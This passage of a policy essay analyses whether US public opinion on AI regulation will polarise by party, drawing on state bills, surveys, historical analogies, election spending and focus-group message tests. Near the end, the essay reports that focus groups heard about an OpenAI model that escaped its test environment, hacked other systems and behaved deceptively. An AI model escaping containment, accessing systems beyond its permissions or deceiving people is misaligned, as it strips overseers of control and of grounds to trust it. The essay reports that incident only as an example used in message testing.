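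Ten insurance associations, two chambers of commerce and two insurance agents opposed Colorado's insurance bill or asked for major changes, while twelve civil rights, consumer and economic justice groups supported it. No academics testified. A year later, six academics supported a bill restricting facial recognition, and only two witnesses opposed it, one of them from the facial recognition company Clearview AI. Some Republicans who had spoken against the insurance bill voted for the facial recognition bill.

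The facial recognition bill also shows how the policy area affects debate. It covered schools as well as the police, so the debate didn't turn into the parties' usual argument about crime.

Business interests can push Republicans towards regulation too. The head of the American Bail Coalition, a trade group for companies that insure bail, helped write Idaho's law. Those companies lose customers when software leads judges to release people without bail.

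The case studies can't show which trigger matters most. Colorado's two bills differed in the problem they addressed, their witnesses, their policy area and whether they regulated private companies or public bodies. A Republican might simply object more to rules for insurers than to rules for school cameras. The study also covers only bills that became law, so it leaves out any that partisan conflict killed.

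The survey is weaker evidence because only about 2% of the legislators invited took part, in late 2021 and early 2022. Of those who responded, 76% of Democrats and 70% of Republicans said AI's social and ethical risks were a major concern. The parties disagreed much more about particular uses. 51% of Democrats and 18% of Republicans thought the risks of police use of AI outweighed the benefits. For autonomous weapons, the figures were 65% and 29%. The sample had roughly 43 Democrats and 84 Republicans, so the margin of error on each gap is about ±18 points. These two differences are therefore probably real, but a 12-point gap on automating jobs could easily be noise.

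### Why early agreement narrowed

Jacobson and colleagues suspect that some of the early agreement was superficial. Democrats may have accepted weak rules as a first step, and Republicans as an easy way to avoid stronger ones. Both could vote for the same bill until somebody proposed stronger rules. In the survey, 67% of Democrats but only 38% of Republicans preferred formal government regulation to something looser.

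AI also became linked to subjects on which the parties already had positions, such as racial discrimination. AI developers, which had left much of the early lobbying to their customers, became better organised. The risks became more concrete, so legislators had less reason to defer to academics.

A bill in Congress will soon test this account. In summer 2026 Representatives Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, and Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced the FRONTIER Act, which would set safety and transparency requirements for advanced AI. *Voters want rules for AI. Democrats are ready to write them* (Trahan, 2026) describes a tougher version that Trahan is now drafting, which would place independent evaluators inside the largest AI companies, make developers report near misses, and let the government pause a model if its developer failed to deal with a catastrophic risk. If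 Obernolte and other Republicans support the new version, agreement on catastrophic risk goes deeper than Jacobson and colleagues' account suggests. If they support only the old one, AI will have followed the same path in Congress as in Illinois.

### AI and the climate conditions

Four conditions seem to have helped sort American opinion on climate change: a policy that mainly hurt one party's allies, messengers from one party, organised opposition, and repeated news coverage. AI meets some of these conditions better than others.

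The burdens of AI policy don't yet fall mainly on one party's side. Strict rules would hurt AI companies and their investors, who have given money to both parties. But rapid growth in AI also has harms, and many of them fall on Republicans, such as rural voters who live near new data centers. Climate policy was different in 1997, when doing nothing did little visible harm to Republican areas.

AI is closer to meeting the condition about messengers. For years the best-known people warning of catastrophe were scientists and executives. A few days before the November 2026 elections, Mills and Curi reported in *Democrats see AI hate as winning issue heading into 2028* (2026) that Democrats were turning anxiety about AI into a rallying cry. ABC News' *Democratic political group launches new push to shape AI agenda* (2026) describes an effort to answer voters' concerns before the next presidential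 election. Republicans such as Josh Hawley also warn about AI, but none of them leads the party.

Organised opposition has attacked the policies and the people proposing them more than the evidence. When AI executives called for government oversight in September, Vice President JD Vance said it felt like a "Trojan horse" (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *Where the candidates stand on AI*). He suspects that large companies want rules their smaller competitors can't afford. A Republican can share that suspicion and still think AI is dangerous. In the climate debate, by contrast, think tanks gave politicians arguments against the science itself. The AI industry is also divided. *The AI Factions* (Gage, 2026) reports that Anthropic gave $40 million to an organisation that supports candidates who favour AI safety rules.

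AI now meets the condition about news coverage, and a presidential campaign will bring more coverage. Two other conditions are only partly met, and the opposition has mostly not disputed the facts. Yet the partisan gap on whether AI is developing too fast was already 22 points in September, while the gap on whether global warming had begun was 4 points in 1997. The questions are too different for an exact comparison, but new issues may sort faster now than they did in the 1990s.

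### A virus and a food

Attitudes to COVID-19 sorted by party within months, while attitudes to genetically modified food have hardly sorted after decades. The first four rows of the table come from Pew Research Center surveys, which count people who lean towards a party with that party. The last row comes from Gallup, which lists independents separately.

| Answer | Date | Democrats (%) | Republicans (%) | Partisan gap |
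|---|---|---|---|---|
| Genetically modified food is worse for health | 2016 | 40 | 39 | +1 |
| COVID-19 is a major threat to Americans' health | Mid-March 2020 | 59 | 33 | +26 |
| COVID-19 is a major threat to Americans' health | Late March 2020 | 78 | 52 | +26 |
| COVID-19 is a major threat to Americans' health | July 2020 | 85 | 46 | +39 |
| I have had a COVID-19 vaccine | September 2021 | 92 | 56 | +36 |

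In March 2020, bad news about COVID-19 raised worry by 19 points in both parties within about ten days, leaving the already wide gap between them unchanged. Then the president began pressing states to reopen while many Democratic governors kept their restrictions, and the parties moved in opposite directions. After a shocking AI accident, worry might likewise rise in both parties at first, then diverge once leaders disagreed about what to do.

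Genetically modified food never had such leaders. Companies and campaigners fought over it for years, but neither party took a side. In 2016 Congress passed a labelling law that overrode state rules. The Senate approved it 63 to 30 with support from both parties, and Barack Obama signed it. Preemption can therefore pass without becoming identified with either party, at least when few voters are paying attention.

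The theory of identity-protective cognition predicts that group loyalty matters less when a mistake could hurt the person who makes it. The vaccine figures fit this prediction poorly, since the partisan gap was 36 points even though refusing a vaccine during a pandemic was a personal risk. Partisanship may therefore affect more than the theory suggests people's beliefs about AI in their own lives, such as whether a chatbot is safe for their children.

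The president has a strong interest in AI, as was true of COVID-19, and AI has critics in both parties, as genetically modified food does. The president's interest probably matters more for sorting, because presidents get far more coverage than anyone else.

### A cause against a president, or a president's cause

Democrats won both houses of Congress in November (Franzen, 2026, *What the 'Blue Wave' in the 2026 U.S. midterm election means*), but Trump can still veto anything they pass (Revell, 2026, *How Democrats’ midterm gains could reshape the political landscape for AI*). Democrats could therefore spend two years passing AI bills for him to veto. *Washington's AI paralysis* (Basu, 2026) describes Trump as "all gas, no brakes" on AI, so he would readily veto them. Voters would learn which side each party was on much more clearly from these vetoes than they did from the Republican quarrels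 of 2025.

If safety became the opposition's cause in this way, Republicans would probably worry less, starting with those who follow politics closely. If the share of Republicans who tell AP-NORC that AI is developing too fast fell by at least 7 points from September's 54%, with no similar drop among Democrats, the change would be too large to attribute to sampling error. A rise among Democrats alone would also widen the gap, but it would not show that Republicans were reacting against Democrats.

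How far Democrats pursue this depends partly on what they think won them votes. In an NBC exit poll that Gage cites, 56% of voters called AI and data centers a crucial or major factor in their choice. But Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) note in *US Midterms Favor Candidates Backing AI Regulation* that more voters said the same about other issues, including corruption and the cost of living. This kind of question exaggerates the importance of minor issues because voters can call every issue important. When another survey limited voters to two issues, only 6% named AI.

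Trump could also adopt the cause himself. The Associated Press reports that 67% of adults disapproved of his handling of AI in September, which gives him a reason to change course. Many Republicans hadn't yet formed an opinion of his policy, so they might follow him. The clearest evidence that they had would be if, within weeks of a speech by Trump, Republicans became more worried about losing control of AI while Democrats' level of worry changed little.

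But leaders can't always persuade their own voters. Trump's first administration paid to speed up the development of COVID-19 vaccines, yet Republicans were much slower than Democrats to get vaccinated. When he recommended the vaccines to a crowd in Alabama in August 2021, after other conservatives had spent months casting doubt on them, some people booed. A president who endorsed AI safety in 2027 would probably have more influence than one who did so after years of telling supporters not to worry.

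### Older disputes

Attitudes to AI could also sort by party if AI becomes part of an argument that already divides the parties, most likely the one over energy. Gage distinguishes six political factions in the AI debate, and an earlier edition of *The AI Factions* lists "climate cost" among the grievances of the left-wing populists. But some of these populists think it is a mistake to tie AI regulation to the fight over data centers.

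The Annenberg Public Policy Center's polls could detect this change. In 2026 the parties were much further apart on AI's effect on the environment (21 points) than on its overall effect (5 to 7 points). If people came to see AI mainly as an environmental problem, the gap on overall effect should grow towards the gap on the environment. If neither gap changed, the environment would be just one partisan aspect of AI among several.

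Speech and bias could have a similar effect on the right. Trump's December 2025 order on state laws used a ban on algorithmic discrimination as its example of bad regulation. According to the same edition of Gage's guide, some groups use "safety" to mean preventing extinction and others use it to mean preventing bias and discrimination, so a Republican who hears about an "AI safety bill" may not know which is meant. Votes in state legislatures would show whether this matters. If Republicans support bills on loss of control but oppose similar bills that also require bias audits, the link to discrimination is driving them away.

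### Company labels and company money

Voters might also judge warnings about AI by the politics of the company giving them. OpenAI's reputation is already better among Republicans than among Democrats, while Anthropic's was almost the same in both parties in 2026. Anthropic's spending on elections could change that, especially if Republicans came to see it as a Democratic donor. A widening gap between the parties in their view of Anthropic would be an early sign. Better evidence would be an experiment in which Republicans believed a safety warning less when it came from Anthropic than when the same warning came from a company they like.

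Spending by political funds focused on AI has not yet divided neatly by party. According to Gage, these funds spent $72.3 million on the 2026 elections, with about $27.9 million coming from funds that favour light regulation and $44.4 million from funds that favour safety rules or want to limit the industry's power. The best-funded network on each side had separate arms to support Democrats and Republicans. In one Florida district, the light-regulation network supported the Democrat, Jared Moskowitz, and the safety network supported the Republican, Scott Singer.

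The results may push each network towards one party. The safety network's Democrats won and most of its Republicans lost. The light-regulation network backed Republicans in the three competitive races it entered and lost all three. It has more than $20 million left and says it will return in 2028. If it then spends almost entirely on Republicans and the safety network drops its Republican arm, voters in every close race will hear each position from the same party. But donors who want to win may instead look for Democrats friendlier to their position.

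### Populists of left and right

Data centers are the best example of populists from both sides working together. Voters in ten states decided 41 local measures on them in November and went against the industry in all but one, Gage reports. Krueger (2026), an AI researcher who campaigns for a pause on AI, argues in *The midterms weren’t really about data centers* that such a pause is what voters really want. The votes don't settle whether that is true, because someone can oppose a data center that is noisy and might raise their electricity bill and still use a chatbot every day.

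The alliance is narrower than those results suggest. By Gage's account, left-wing populists object to who controls AI rather than to the technology, and they want to make the industry's money a political liability. Two of their funds list ten different candidates as targets, nine of them Republicans, and all ten lost. Most lost in a year when Democrats gained more than 40 House seats, so the funds can't claim much of the credit. But right-wing populists may not want to keep working with groups that spend nearly all their money against Republicans.

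The next vote in Congress on preemption would be a good test of the populist alliance. If Republicans such as Hawley vote with the Democrats again, even after AI has become a Democratic campaign issue, the alliance is intact. Another sign would be if measures against data centers keep winning by similar margins in Republican and Democratic counties.

### A new president

A change of party in the White House in January 2029 would be the most informative event. If a Democrat took office, the partisan gap in trust in the government to regulate AI would probably reverse again, as it did after Trump replaced Biden.

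How beliefs about the danger would change matters more. If Republicans became the more worried party again under a Democratic president, the 2026 gap was mostly a reaction to who was in charge. If Democrats stayed more worried, fear of AI would have become a lasting part of Democratic identity. Climate opinion has followed this second pattern. Under presidents of both parties, Democrats have remained more likely than Republicans to say that global warming has begun.

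### Evidence from other countries

If AI fits naturally into the old argument between left and right, it should divide people in other countries too. Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed 14,239 adults in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States in December 2025. They showed people pairs of imaginary plans for regulating AI and asked which they preferred. Each plan put either safety or innovation first, gave authority to governments or companies, and worked nationally or internationally. They combined these features at random, which let them measure how much each one affected people's choices.

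Safety had the largest effect on people's choices. They chose a plan that put safety first about 56% of the time and one that put innovation first about 44% of the time, and the United States had one of the strongest preferences for safety. People's views of how risky AI is also affected their choices, but whether they were on the left or the right did not. Political leaning also didn't predict how strongly they thought AI needs regulation.

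AI may therefore lack the built-in left-right division that climate change has in several countries, and party leaders would have to create one.

But the result is weaker evidence about Americans than it seems, because Lundgren and Tallberg combined all seven countries in their analysis of ideology, and only 14% of the respondents were American. If ideology shifted Americans' choices by 10 points and nobody else's, the combined effect would be about 1.4 points. They also asked respondents about left and right instead of parties, and the plans in the survey concerned AI in workplaces, policing and war, not loss of control.

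Attitudes to AI can sort by party in a country with several parties, though only one party may stand out. *What do people expect from Artificial Intelligence?* reports a March 2024 survey of 1,756 Americans and 1,800 Germans. Supporters of the US Democrats and the German Greens cared more than others in their countries about whether AI services were accurate, prevented harmful content, reduced bias and promoted positive social values. On reducing bias, the gap between Greens and other Germans was about a third of a point larger on a seven-point scale than the gap between Democrats and other Americans.

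Respondents were rating what they wanted from a service, however, which is different from wanting the government to restrict it. Women rated preventing harmful content about half a point higher than men did, averaged across the two countries.

### What safety advocates disagree about

People who campaign on AI risk broadly agree that it would be bad if one party became hostile to their cause, but they disagree about how to prevent this and how much to sacrifice to do so.

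Some people want AI safety campaigners to avoid campaigning on anything else. They argue that someone who warns about human extinction and also complains about housing policy loses listeners who would have agreed about AI, and makes AI safety look like one item in a political package. They often cite climate campaigners, who they think made it easy for opponents to dismiss climate change as a left-wing hobby.

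The dates don't fit that story very well. The partisan gap on global warming had reached 34 points by 2008, a decade before leading Democrats combined climate policy with job guarantees and health care in the Green New Deal. Idaho's law better supports the more modest rule of keeping AI safety bills separate from problems that already divide the parties. Even that rule has a drawback, because most voters worry about jobs, children and data centers.

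Others want to put most of their effort into winning over the right. Democratic voters are already worried, and no federal law can pass before 2029 without Trump's signature or two-thirds of both houses. Some in this camp also think the left makes a poor ally because many left-wing critics consider AI overhyped, a view that fits poorly with warnings that it could become too powerful to control. Left-leaning advocates reply that plenty of people on the left take extinction seriously. They also think the safety movement has paid too little attention to the danger of a few people using AI to gain enormous power, and that courting a party keen to win a race with China will make this worse.

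Most of the Republicans the safety network supported lost their elections, but so did many other Republicans. The results therefore do not show that courting the right is hopeless, though they do leave fewer Republicans in Congress who owe anything to AI safety donors.

A third group would accept a champion from one party. *AI safety has been getting polarization wrong* (garrison, 2026) argues that when a partisan takes up a popular position, the partisan looks better and the position looks no worse. Its examples include Trump, who backed down over tariffs after fierce partisan criticism because the policy was unpopular. On this argument, convincing him to move on AI requires making the issue much more prominent, and many of the people with the largest audiences are partisans. The essay also favours supporting right-wing groups that work on AI risk.

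The tariff example shows that an unpopular president can be pressured, but not that voters won't sort in the meantime. The evidence from climate opinion is mixed. Belief in warming did not fall among strong Republicans during the Kyoto campaign of 1997, so having a Democratic champion seemed harmless at first. But Republican belief fell a long way over the next three decades.

Much of this dispute depends on the timescale people have in mind. Someone who expects dangerous AI within two or three years may sensibly accept whatever laws a Democratic majority can pass and deal with sorting later. California, New York and Illinois have already passed laws on advanced AI, so progress doesn't depend entirely on federal action. Someone who thinks the rules will have to last for decades should worry more about sorting, since a law that one party passes alone is easier for the other to repeal.

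### Messages for conservatives and liberals

Campaigners choosing among these strategies would like to know whether any message about catastrophe works with both conservatives and liberals. Engagious, a firm that tests political messages, looked for one in July and August 2026, using separate groups of conservative men, conservative women, liberal men and liberal women. In a dial test, people turn a dial as they listen to show how they feel about each part of a message.

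Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) recommends a message in four steps. It starts with present problems such as jobs, data centers and harm to children, then describes a recent incident, and then turns to future catastrophes. It ends with specific rules, including government tests, compulsory reporting of incidents and a way to switch AI off in a crisis. This order conflicts with the advice to avoid second causes, since it uses everyday worries to get people to listen to the warning about catastrophes.

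The first round of groups heard that Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who run leading AI companies, had warned about catastrophe. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not. For the second round, Engagious replaced the executives' warnings with the story of an OpenAI model that had escaped its test environment, hacked other systems and behaved deceptively. Most people had not heard of the incident, and many were horrified. They no longer dismissed future risks as scaremongering.

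Conservatives were more willing to accept specific rules than "more regulation" in general, because they distrusted bureaucracy. Some conservative men worried that China would not restrain itself if the United States did, but most of those men supported a binding international agreement. Some liberals worried instead that companies would ignore the rules or that the government would enforce them badly.

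These findings are useful for writing messages but are weak evidence about the public as a whole. Engagious reports neither dial scores nor the number of participants. It also made several changes to the script between rounds, adding the incident and an admission that AI risk sounds like science fiction, and replacing the claim that AI makes people stupid with the claim that it is dehumanizing. The incident may well have had the largest effect, but confirming that would require a group that heard the new script minus the incident.

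Participants also thought the arguments in a rival, optimistic script were weak, but Engagious tested that script too, and AI companies might write a better one. More importantly, participants reacted to the escaped model before any politician told them what to think. Outside a focus group, conservatives might first hear about such an incident from a Democrat demanding a new law, or from a president telling them not to worry.
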